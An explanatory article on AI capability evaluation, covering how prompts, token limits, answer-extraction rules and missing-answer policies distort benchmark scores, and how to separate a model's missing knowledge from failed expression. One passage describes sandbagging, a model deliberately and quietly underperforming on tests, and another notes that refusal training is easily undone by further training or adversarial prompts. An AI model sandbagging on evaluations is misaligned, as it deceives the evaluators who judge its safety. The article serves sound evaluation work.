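# Telling a language model that cannot express an answer from one that does not know it

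## How a model's answer becomes a score

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do or what it knows. For a language model, a program that generates text, the test usually consists of hundreds or thousands of questions. Software marks the model's responses and produces a score, most often the percentage correct. Developers use these scores to compare models, and both developers and governments use them to judge whether a model has knowledge that would help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it has the knowledge but did not produce a usable answer, or that it produced a usable answer and the software misread it.

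Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and found a more extreme case, in which a setting in the test software kept the model from answering at all. The test, SecEval, has 2,189 multiple-choice questions and tells the model to "respond with the letters ABCD only". Such answers are short, and the software capped each response at five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which does not accept a cap below 16 tokens, so every request failed. The marking software searched Azure's error messages for answer letters, and a few happened to match the key. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%, or six or seven questions. With the cap at 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

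### How a language model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but other languages often need several tokens per word. For example, a 12-word German title by Einstein comes to 27 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the textbook's simplified example, which has a four-word vocabulary, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response or reaches a limit that the tester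 has set.

The probabilities come at the end of a long calculation. The software replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through the many layers of a neural network. The network's weights are the numbers that training has fixed. Its activations are the intermediate results that it computes for one particular text. A new prompt changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. From the activations of the last layer the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

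p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Here u(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and τ is the temperature, a setting the tester chooses. The probabilities in the example above come from logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 at a temperature of 1. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. Sampling means picking a token at random according to these probabilities, while greedy decoding means always picking the most probable one. With sampling, a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

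A tester with full access to a model can examine more than the text it writes. Suppose that after a four-option question the model gives the token "The" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.20, and "A", "C" and "D" 0.05 each. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, "The", so the answer that the marking software records depends on how the sentence continues. Comparing only the probabilities of the four letters, which come from the same weights and activations, gives B immediately.

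A model's answer also depends heavily on how far the developer has trained it. The first and longest stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what the text asks. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and produced "The small dog crossed the road." That failure is poor evidence about the model's French. Instruction tuning, a later stage, trains the model further on many thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, which makes it much more likely to answer a question. Developers also include examples of refusals in this training, so the model learns to turn some questions down.

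A tester can get answers out of a base model by arranging the prompt so that the answer is the natural continuation. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", a good base model gives "Charles" a high probability. Putting a few solved examples before the question, called few-shot prompting, works similarly. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the examples seem to help mainly by demonstrating the task and the form of the answer, since even examples with wrong answers can raise a score.

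### Test formats and chance level

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers two main test formats. In a multiple-choice test, the model selects from several given answers. In an open-ended test, many responses can be correct, and a grader compares each response with written criteria.

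Multiple-choice answers are far easier to mark than open-ended ones, but a model can reach the correct option by ruling out the others. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, gives this as one reason the British government's AI Security Institute relies more on open-ended questions. Another is that people who use a chatbot do not give it four options to choose from. Responses to the institute's questions are 100 to 400 words long, and a second language model grades most of them, after staff have checked its grades against those of human experts. The institute typically collects five responses to each question and averages the grades to even out the effect of sampling.

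Chance level is the score that guessing would earn. It is 25% with four options, 50% on true-or-false questions and close to zero on open-ended ones. Guessers' scores vary around that level, especially on a short test. Someone who guesses at 100 four-option questions will usually score between 17% and 33%. SecEval has no single chance level, because 927 of its questions have more than one correct option and the software gives credit only for the exact set of letters. A guesser who picked one letter at random each time would score about 14%. GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% was far below that, which should make a tester suspicious, because even a model that knew nothing about computer security would have got some answers right by luck if it answered in the required form.

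A score at chance level is harder to interpret. A model without the knowledge would get this score, but a model that wrote "A" in reply to everything would get roughly the same, whatever it knew, as long as the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

### One question, five stages

Berriche and colleagues write the path from question to score as a formula:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

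S(m) is the score of model m. The other letters stand for the stages of the test, read from the inside out. A question from MMLU, a widely used collection of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, can illustrate these stages. The question is what the expression "a" + "ab" produces in the programming language Python. The options are (A) an error, (B) aab, (C) ab and (D) a ab. The plus sign joins the two strings, so the correct answer is B.

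D is the dataset, which consists of the questions, the options and the answer key. If the key listed C for this question by mistake, the software would mark every correct response wrong.

P is the prompt specification, the rules for turning a dataset entry into the text the model receives. They cover the instructions, any solved examples and the special markers that a chat model needs around a user's message. For this question, the prompt might be an instruction to reply with the option letter, followed by the question, its options and the word "Answer:".

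I stands for inference, which means running the model. Its inputs are the model m, the finished prompt P(D), and settings such as the temperature, the maximum number of tokens and any stop sequence (a string of characters at which the software cuts off the response). The output is text. One model might write "B", and another might write "Adding two strings joins them, so the answer is B."

E is extraction and scoring. Software, or a second language model, picks the final answer out of the text and compares it with the key. If the software takes the first capital letter from A to D, it reads "B" correctly, but in the longer response it takes the A of "Adding" and marks a correct answer wrong.

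Aggregation combines the marks for individual questions into one score. At this step, or earlier during scoring, the evaluator must decide how to treat invalid responses, meaning outputs from which no answer can be extracted. If a model gives 600 valid answers on a test of 1,000 questions and 450 are correct, its score is 45% when divided by all questions and 75% when divided by valid answers alone. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often look at both the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those the model attempted, because the gap shows where the model did not try.

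The model appears in the formula only once, inside I. People choose everything else, and changing any of those choices can change S(m) even when m stays the same. Berriche and colleagues therefore treat a score as a result of the whole pipeline rather than a property of the model. In the SecEval case, one setting inside I accounted for an 81-percentage-point difference.

### The ways to be marked wrong

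Four quite different things can stand behind the same wrong mark on the Python question:

- The knowledge is absent. The model writes a clear answer in the right form, such as "C", and it is wrong. Or it replies that it does not know.
- The model cannot produce the answer. Something in its weights may favour B, but what it writes is gibberish, an endlessly repeated phrase or nothing at all. It lacks output competence, the ability to produce a fluent, complete answer in the form that the test requires. Further training can do this kind of damage to a model that used to answer well.
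- The model declines. Training or some other safeguard leads it to refuse, which is unlikely with a question about Python and quite likely with one about toxins.
- The evaluator loses the answer. The request fails, a token limit cuts the response off, the extraction rule picks up the wrong letter, or the key is wrong.

Some responses fit two of these descriptions. A model that explains its reasoning when the prompt asked for a single letter has departed from the required form, and a stricter or cruder extraction rule then misses an answer that a human reader would find. Whether that counts against the model depends on the purpose of the test. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to measure whether a model follows a format, so in their own standardised version they used a language model to find the answer anywhere in the response.

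Test records often show which cause was responsible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs and to read them, especially those from failed runs, looking for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. For example, opening any SecEval record for GPT-5.4 would have revealed an error message. Reading the records helps less when the response is only "C", because a model that never learned the answer and a model whose output does not reflect what it learned can both write that letter.

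Grading categories can also hide why a model gave no answer. The sample instructions that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen print for an automated grader include a grade of "N", for no answer, which applies both when the respondent refuses on ethical grounds and when it says it doesn't know. This sensibly separates non-answers from wrong answers, but a tester cannot tell from the number of "N" grades whether a model is ignorant or unwilling.

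### Why the cause matters for safety

When a company is choosing a model to write software, a score that is too low can lead it to reject a good product. When a developer or a government tests for dangerous knowledge, a low score is reassuring and may support a decision to release the model. Lost answers, refusals and broken output all tend to lower the score, which makes the model look safer. A high score on a well-made test is difficult to get without the ability being tested, unless the model has seen the answers in training or found a way to cheat, but a low score is easy to get, and the test software alone can cause it.

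The four causes also carry very different risks. If the model lacks the knowledge, a user cannot get it by rephrasing the question. If the evaluator lost the answers, anyone who runs the model with ordinary settings can already get the dangerous knowledge, just as any customer with a large enough token limit could get GPT-5.4's knowledge of computer security. If the model refused, the knowledge stays out of reach only while the safeguard works. Broken output is the least certain case, because the knowledge may have been lost along with the fluency or may still be in the weights, where a little more training could make it usable again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore stresses elicitation, which means using better prompts, examples, tools or training to draw out what a model can do. Its guidance warns that without elicitation, evaluators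 may underestimate capabilities that a model has but does not show under its default settings.

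## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

Linguists separated knowledge from its expression long before anyone tested a language model. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) called what speakers know of their language "competence" and what they do with it in concrete situations "performance". Recorded speech contains false starts, broken rules and changes of plan, which Chomsky attributed to limited memory, distraction and error. He held that performance would mirror competence only in an ideal speaker without such limits. He also warned that speakers' reports about their own knowledge can be wrong, and the same caution applies to a model that replies "I don't know."

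Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machine learning using two cases from psychology. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that objects fall. But when researchers showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Poor motor control had hidden what they knew. In the other case, researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim with sign language, because chimpanzees might fail to learn speech only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. In both cases the researchers removed a suspected obstacle and tested again. The infants succeeded, while Nim's continued failure made it more likely that he really lacked the ability.

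(Competence in Chomsky's sense is different from output competence. On a test of factual knowledge, poor output competence is one of the obstacles.)

### Obstacles in language models

Psychologists use the term "task demand" for a difficulty that comes from the test rather than from the ability being tested. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured the effect of task demands on 13 openly available base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One experiment used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding version, the prompt asked which sentence was more grammatical and required the answer "1" or "2". In the less demanding version, the researchers checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. The models generally did better in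 the less demanding version.

Hu and Frank ran similar comparisons on word prediction, analogies and trick arithmetic questions. The gap between the more and less demanding tests was smaller in larger models, and this effect was statistically significant in every domain except the trick questions. They also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests. Today's leading models have no trouble answering "1" or "2", so these results matter most for small models and, plausibly, for models that further training has damaged.

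Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the distinction without the word "knowledge", which some readers would reserve for humans. On their definition, performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They name three kinds of obstacle:

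- Task demands, like the instruction to answer "1" or "2".
- Limits on computation. One experimental model can repeat an internal processing step as often as the tester chooses. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured the correct "glow sticks".
- Interference, where one process inside the network disrupts another. Small networks trained on a form of addition can develop a general method for it and still get new sums wrong, because memorised answers get in the way.

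Not everyone accepts that the distinction applies to language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that people handle deeply nested sentences better with more time and memory, but that there is no reason to think either would change a language model's behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute that provides some evidence against this. Humans had at first outperformed models on nested sentences, but the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better. This shows that removing an obstacle can change a model's result, even if the obstacles differ from human ones.

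### Five senses of "the model knows p"

Let p be a piece of information, such as the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany. People who say that a model knows p may mean any of the following, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. The model gives p on the standard test.
2. The model regularly gives p under some ordinary prompt.
3. The model ranks p above the wrong answers, judging by the probabilities it assigns.
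4. A tester can read p from the model's activations.
5. The model gives p after brief training on material that does not contain p.

*Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the strictest sense, in which a model knows something if it correctly answers the matching question. The result can depend on how the question is worded. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". This model would fail a standard test that used the longer wording, even though an ordinary prompt gets the right answer.

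The word "regularly" matters because sampling can produce a correct answer by luck. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) credits a model with latent knowledge of a biomedical term's catalogue number if at least one of 50 sampled responses is correct. This test is reasonable for long numbers, which are hard to guess, but on a four-option question random guessing would almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 tries. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used the share of sampled answers that are correct, which makes knowing a matter of degree.

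A model can also rank the right answer first without being able to give it when asked. In Hu and Frank's grammar experiment, the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance (50%) when they had to answer "1" or "2", and comparing the sentences' probabilities directly generally gave better results. Hu and Frank used only one prompt for this task, so a different wording might have worked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case with a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker can track a character's mistaken belief. A base model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

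Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turn ranking into a number. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The researchers paired each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three of the eight pairs, so K was 0.375. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, ranked the correct answer higher in all eight. In this case, the activations contained information that distinguished the correct answers from the wrong ones, even though the model ranked a wrong answer first.

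The same example shows that the five senses are not strictly ordered. "Volvo" has a probability of 0.012, so it would appear at least once in 50 samples about 45% of the time. A one-in-50 rule would therefore often credit Gemma with knowing "Volvo", even though Gemma ranks it far below "BMW".

Information that a probe can read from a model may also have no effect on what the model does. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who set four conditions for saying that a model believes something: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe that finds the right answer is evidence of accuracy but not of use, which requires the model's behaviour to depend on the information.

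In the loosest sense, a model knows something if the information is in its weights, even if it does not reach the activations. Suppose further training damages a network's early layers, so that it no longer processes chemistry questions properly. The later weights that used to supply a boiling point may be intact, but nothing activates them, and a probe cannot detect the answer. Brief training on other chemistry questions repairs the early layers, and the model can give the boiling point again. This training must not include that boiling point, because the model could then have relearned it.

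None of the five senses matches what philosophers usually mean by knowledge. Under one definition that Fierro and colleagues adapt to language models, a model knows p only if p is true and the model believes everything that follows from p and nothing that contradicts it. The model that answers both "Berlin" and "Hamburg" would not meet this definition. The definition is too demanding for a safety test, because one correct step in a dangerous procedure can help someone even if the model contradicts itself elsewhere.

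### Does not know, cannot say, will not say

A model does not know p if it lacks the information in all five senses of knowing. For example, nothing in its weights can favour the winner of an election held after its training ended. Training on other elections would only improve its guesses. Firestone's equivalent example in humans is an English speaker who cannot understand a Mandarin sentence because they never learned the language.

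A model cannot say p if it has the information in one of the looser senses but does not turn it into a usable answer. This may be true of a base model that responds to a question with five more questions, or of a damaged model that only repeats one word.

A model will not say p if it could give the answer but does something else instead. It may refuse, openly declining to answer, or it may deliberately underperform, often called sandbagging, by doing worse than it could on particular tests or topics without giving any sign of it. "Deliberate" here means that the drop in performance is selective and serves some goal or instruction, unlike a drop caused by damage or chance. It need not imply a conscious decision. Unlike a refusal, deliberate underperformance is hard to detect by reading the responses.

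Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that refusal training changes how often a model tries to do something but has little effect on how well it performs when it does try. They point out that such training changes the weights relatively little, that a small amount of further training easily undoes it, and that adversarial prompts get around it. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer, but it isn't evidence that the model does know, because a model can also refuse to explain a procedure that it would have got wrong.

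### The argument from failed expression

The case for treating a failure of expression as different from a failure of knowledge runs as follows:

1. A wrong mark shows that a model's output fell short of the standard under the conditions of one test.
2. The output depends on the model's knowledge and on other things, such as how it processes the question, how much computation it can use, whether it can produce the required form and whether it refuses.
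3. Any of these other things can go wrong while the knowledge remains.
4. A model with the knowledge can therefore get the same wrong mark as a model without it.
5. So a wrong mark does not, by itself, show that the knowledge is absent.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is a factual claim, and the experiments on task demands support it for the abilities they tested. How much the conclusion matters depends on how likely each explanation is. Suppose that a model that knows the answers gets 10% of four-option questions wrong when its output works properly, while a model that guesses gets 75% wrong. One wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the model is guessing by 7.5. If damaged output makes the model that knows the answers get 75% wrong too, a wrong answer leaves those odds unchanged. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) states the general principle that a failure shows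 a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the capacity being present.

The argument is easy to abuse, because someone can always suggest a hidden obstacle after a failure. It can show only that knowledge may be present. A person who blames an obstacle should say what it is, remove it and repeat the test, as the researchers did with Nim. The distinction also limits what a good score can prove. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference partly by using a shortcut. It tended to accept any conclusion made up of words from the premises.

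### Is knowledge that nobody can reach a capability?

A sceptic can accept this argument and still ask why it matters. If no practical prompt makes a model give the answer, the model cannot help anyone who needs that answer, and calling it capable seems to use the word too loosely.

Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X best explains its output. They call this aiming "trying", without implying that the model has intentions. The background conditions include the prompt, the sampling method and any filters around the model. A poor prompt does not remove a model's ability, just as a badly lit room does not remove a person's ability to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

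They also propose a test of whether a model is trying to answer a question. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 for every question fails this test, even though its answer is correct. The test stops a tester from crediting a model with an answer that the prompt supplied.

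On this definition, a model has the capability to give an answer if it regularly does so under some suitable prompt, even if the standard test misses it. An answer that returns only after retraining is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as a new model, so strictly speaking the capability belongs to the new model. They add that if very little training was enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and that the computing power needed could measure how hard the ability is to draw out.

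They also consider a model whose refusal training works so well that no prompt can make it try to produce hate speech. Most people would say that the training removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. One solution they discuss is to count an ability only if some action that leads to it is practically available to the model, measured by how likely the model is to take that action. With this amendment, the sceptic is right about that model as long as nobody changes it.

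People do change models, however, and what they can change depends on their access. Harding and Sharadin's own example is a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model together with the filter lacks the harmful ability, but the model itself keeps it, and anyone who can run the model without the filter can use it. The same reasoning extends to other kinds of access:

| Who has the model | What they can change | When hidden knowledge matters |
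|---|---|---|
| A customer using a chatbot | The wording of the prompt | When some ordinary prompt produces the answer |
| A programmer whose access includes token probabilities | The prompt and the way of choosing an answer | Also when the model ranks the answer first |
| Anyone with a copy of the weights, including a thief | Everything, including the weights | Also when a probe can read the answer or brief training brings it back |

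The sceptic's objection is therefore strong for a model that stays on its developer's servers and weak for one that anybody can download. It also weakens if the developer may later release the weights or someone may steal them. But the weights give an attacker no advantage if recovering the knowledge takes as much data and computing power as teaching it to a model that never had it. A probe that can only recognise the right answer among candidates is also of little use to someone who cannot come up with the candidates.

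What a user can do with a model is also separate from what the model can do alone. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that could not create it alone.

### When the form is part of the ability

Sometimes the form of an answer is part of what a test should measure, rather than an obstacle to measuring it. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. In Hu and Frank's example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into stories about everyday objects adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

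Choosing a letter is incidental to a chemistry test, so a model that names the correct compound but omits the letter has still shown the chemical knowledge. Writing a program is different, because a program has to run. A model that describes a sorting method perfectly but produces code full of errors may know how sorting works, but it cannot write the program. Some aspects of the code's form are still incidental. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at programming after an update because it had made a superficial change to its code formatting that the marking rule could not process.

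One test of whether a model knew an answer but failed to express it is whether someone who knows nothing about the subject could repair what it wrote. Such a person could match a compound's name to its letter in a multiple-choice question or remove stray symbols around a program, but could not fix a program that sorts the wrong column or put the steps of a laboratory procedure in the right order.

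Researchers still disagree about some cases. Language models did well on puzzles in which they had to continue a pattern of letters, but their scores fell when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. The researchers who found this concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders of the models replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool, and that counting is not analogy. Which side is right depends on the purpose of the test. Counting is an obstacle if the test is for seeing patterns, but it is part of the task if the test is for solving such puzzles unaided. The purpose also matters when testing for dangerous knowledge. A model that gives a correct but garbled list of reagents might help a trained chemist but not a beginner, who would need clear instructions in the right order.

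## When the test software loses a correct answer

A model can know an answer, be willing to give it and still be marked wrong because of a fault in the test software. Berriche and colleagues looked for such faults in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with a total of 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They ran ten models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and eight with downloadable weights, four of them specialised in security. For every benchmark they compared the documentation with the published code, kept the raw outputs and, where possible, changed one setting at a time to see how much it affected the score. They found 15 recurring faults across all five stages from dataset to final score, and every benchmark had at least two.

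Many of these faults arise because a benchmark's creators leave details to whoever runs it. The researchers checked nine settings, such as the token limit and the extraction rule, for each of eight benchmarks. Of these 72 settings, the documentation left 36 undefined, and the published materials conflicted on another eight. The researchers then reran the models with consistent settings and the same questions and answer keys. The average score rose on every benchmark, by between 1.3 points (CTI-Bench) and 32.9 points (CyberMetric). They had chosen cybersecurity partly because its highly structured answers make such faults easy to spot, and they did not test whether the faults are as common in other fields.

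### A prompt that silences the model

CyberMetric's prompt ends with the instruction "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'", where X stands for the letter of the chosen option. Six of the ten models handled this instruction. Of the others, Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of the 500 questions, and Primus-Nemotron returned nothing on 401. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404, sometimes repeatedly until it reached the token limit. Primus-Merged often continued the instructions, adding rules about spaces and quotation marks. The extraction rule found no letter from A to D in these responses, so the software marked them wrong. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0% and Gemma-4 4.0%, while the median for the unaffected models was 91.9%.

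When a plain instruction replaced the placeholder X, all four models gave usable answers. Foundation-Sec scored 85.2% and Gemma-4 scored 95.2%. The placeholder may not account for the whole difference, because the new run also used a different extraction method and made these models write at least 50 tokens, which alone prevents an empty response.

CyberMetric's paper calls for sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but the published code in effect uses greedy decoding. Switching to sampling while keeping the faulty prompt raised Primus-Merged's score from 17.2% to 57.2%. In total, 237 questions changed from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong. The most probable continuation of the prompt was more instructions, but sampling often produced an answer, and far more of those answers were correct than guessing would explain.

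### Cut-off text

A token limit can end a response before the model reaches its answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test. He changed only the limit:

| Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
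| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

When limited to eight tokens, the model got one problem right. It works through a problem before stating the result, so a limit that would suit a one-letter answer cuts it off before it finishes.

A cut-off response can still contain the correct answer. With a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the responses were complete, but 51.55% of the answers were correct, so on at least a tenth of the problems the model gave the correct answer before the limit cut off its response.

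Verma finds a suitable limit by raising it until hardly any responses are cut off and the score stops rising. In a second series of runs, he raised the limit as far as 4,096 tokens. Accuracy stayed at about 93%, and the average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, because most responses ended well before the limit. Something else must therefore explain the 7% of answers still marked wrong.

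Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering need a much higher token limit. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning left no tokens for the answer, and accuracy was 8.4%.

A single-character stop sequence can also lose a correct answer. The software for RedSage-Bench, a test of 30,000 four-option questions, ends each response at the first line break. This is reasonable for a model that gives its letter first and then keeps writing, but Qwen3.6 begins with a section of reasoning, and its first line break comes before any answer. The software cut the response there and passed an empty text to the extraction rule, so the model scored 0.0% on all five tasks.

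Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048 and deleted the finished reasoning before looking for an answer. The score rose to 85.9%. They made these changes together, and 100 tokens might have been too few for the reasoning even without the stop sequence.

### A correct answer that the software cannot find

Extraction usually relies on regular expressions, which are text search patterns. To measure their effect, Verma generated one set of responses to the GSM8K problems, with a limit of 512 tokens, and scored it in three ways. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. Taking only a number that followed four hash signs gave 87.87%, because some responses put their final value elsewhere. The third rule, which looked for phrases such as "final answer" or for an equals sign near the end, gave 54.59% and often picked up a number from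 the middle of the working. The responses were the same each time, so the extraction rules alone caused the difference of almost 36 points.

RedSage-Bench's own software calculates three scores from the same responses, and its documentation does not say which one is official. One, exact matching, requires the response to be the correct letter and nothing else. Another, prefix matching, requires only that the response begin with the correct letter. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact matching and 80.0% under prefix matching, because it typically gave the letter and then continued in prose. GPT-5.4 scored 90.7% under both. A strict rule can therefore make one model look far worse than another when the main difference between them is how much they write after the answer.

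Prefix matching fails when the answer comes late in the response. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS scored 0.1% under both exact and prefix matching and 25.5% under the third method, which searches the response for a letter. Almost none of its responses began with the correct letter, so the search must have found letters later in the text, and these were correct about as often as guesses would be. A tester who saw only the 25.5% could easily conclude that the model knew nothing about cybersecurity, although it averaged about 85% in the standardised run.

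Sometimes the software extracts an answer from the wrong text. On one task from the SECURE benchmark, Primus-Merged replied to 950 of 1,072 questions with an explanation or a copy of the options. The extraction rule took the first letter in the reply, which was often just the A at the top of the copied list. The model scored 11.4% in this run and 78.5% in the standardised run. SECURE had no published extraction rule, so Berriche and colleagues had to reconstruct one, and the low score partly reflects their version.

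Whether the software finds a correct answer also depends on which part of the response it searches. In one CTI-Bench task, models rate the severity of software flaws with a standard code. Primus-Merged gave the correct code in one response, then continued with unrelated text about a course. A rule that searches only the last line misses that code, while a rule that searches the whole response finds it. Across all ten models, the two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a code.

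*xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2% on GSM8K, depending on which of three common test programs extracted the answers.

### What a missing answer counts for

The way an evaluator counts missing answers can change a score a great deal, as in the earlier example of 45% against 75%. Let v be the share of questions with a valid answer, a the accuracy on those valid answers, and c the chance level. There are three common policies:

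- Count every missing answer as wrong. The score is va.
- Leave the missing answers out. The score is a.
- Give each missing answer the credit that a guess would earn. The score is va + (1 − v)c.

The test software in *ABCD* (2026) can give credit by chance. It tries four patterns in turn and, if none of them finds an answer, picks an answer at random.

A hypothetical model gives valid answers to 40% of the questions on a four-option test and gets 80% of those right, so v = 0.4, a = 0.8 and c = 0.25. Its score is 32% under the first policy, 80% under the second and 47% under the third. A tester wants to know its true accuracy, the share of questions it would have got right if every answer had come through. That is between va, or 32%, if all the missing answers would have been wrong, and va + (1 − v), or 92%, if they would all have been right. The gap between these limits is 1 − v, here 60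 points, and adding more questions of the same kind does not narrow it.

Leaving out the missing answers gives the true figure only if the model would have done equally well on those questions. That is doubtful when a token limit caused the losses, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions, which are more likely to be cut off. If missing answers get chance credit instead, the score approaches c as v approaches zero, so a model whose answers were all lost looks like one that is guessing.

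The audit found an extreme real case in another CTI-Bench task, where the model reads descriptions of 1,000 software flaws and has to assign each to a category in a standard catalogue. Gemma-4 produced only two answers that the software could read, and both were correct. CTI-Bench leaves out missing answers, so it reports 100% accuracy. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. The true accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures, so we learn almost nothing from the run about what the model knows.

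Many of Gemma-4's other responses were gibberish rather than answers in an unusual format. One repeated the number 262594 over and over, which looked like the output of a damaged model. But the same weights scored 70.9% under the standardised pipeline, far higher than guessing among hundreds of categories could achieve. Gibberish can therefore come from how a tester runs a model, although the audit did not isolate which setting caused it.

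Other results from the audit show how far each policy can mislead. The share of valid answers in this table follows from the two original scores:

| Model and task | Valid answers | Missing counted as wrong | Missing left out | Standardised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, flaw categories | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 70.9% |
| Primus-Nemotron, SECURE questions on software weaknesses | 9.4% | 9.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
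| Llama-3.3, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 37.4% | 24.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| Foundation-Sec, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 84.5% | 27.8% | 32.9% | 56.4% |

Llama-3.3 scored 24.7%, almost exactly what guessing would give, although it could answer about two thirds of the questions. Leaving out its missing answers gave a score close to the standardised one. The formula put Foundation-Sec's accuracy at 43.3% at most, but the model scored 56.4% in the new run, so the formula's limits are not always reliable. The formula assumes that the software read every valid answer correctly and that the prompt did not lead the model into wrong answers. At least one of these assumptions probably failed for Foundation-Sec.

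### Finding the lost answers

Besides keeping the raw outputs, evaluators can easily publish the share of invalid responses next to the score. Verma also recommends reporting the token limit, the response lengths and how many responses reached the limit. Any reader who knew that 998 of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were missing would disregard both the 100% and the 0.2%.

A low rate of invalid responses does not show that extraction worked, however. When Verma's least accurate rule found none of its phrases, it took the last number in the response, so it nearly always returned something. Its invalid-response rate would have been low even though it missed more than a third of the correct answers. Stray letters in SecEval's error messages also passed as answers. Someone has to compare a sample of the extracted answers with the responses they came from.

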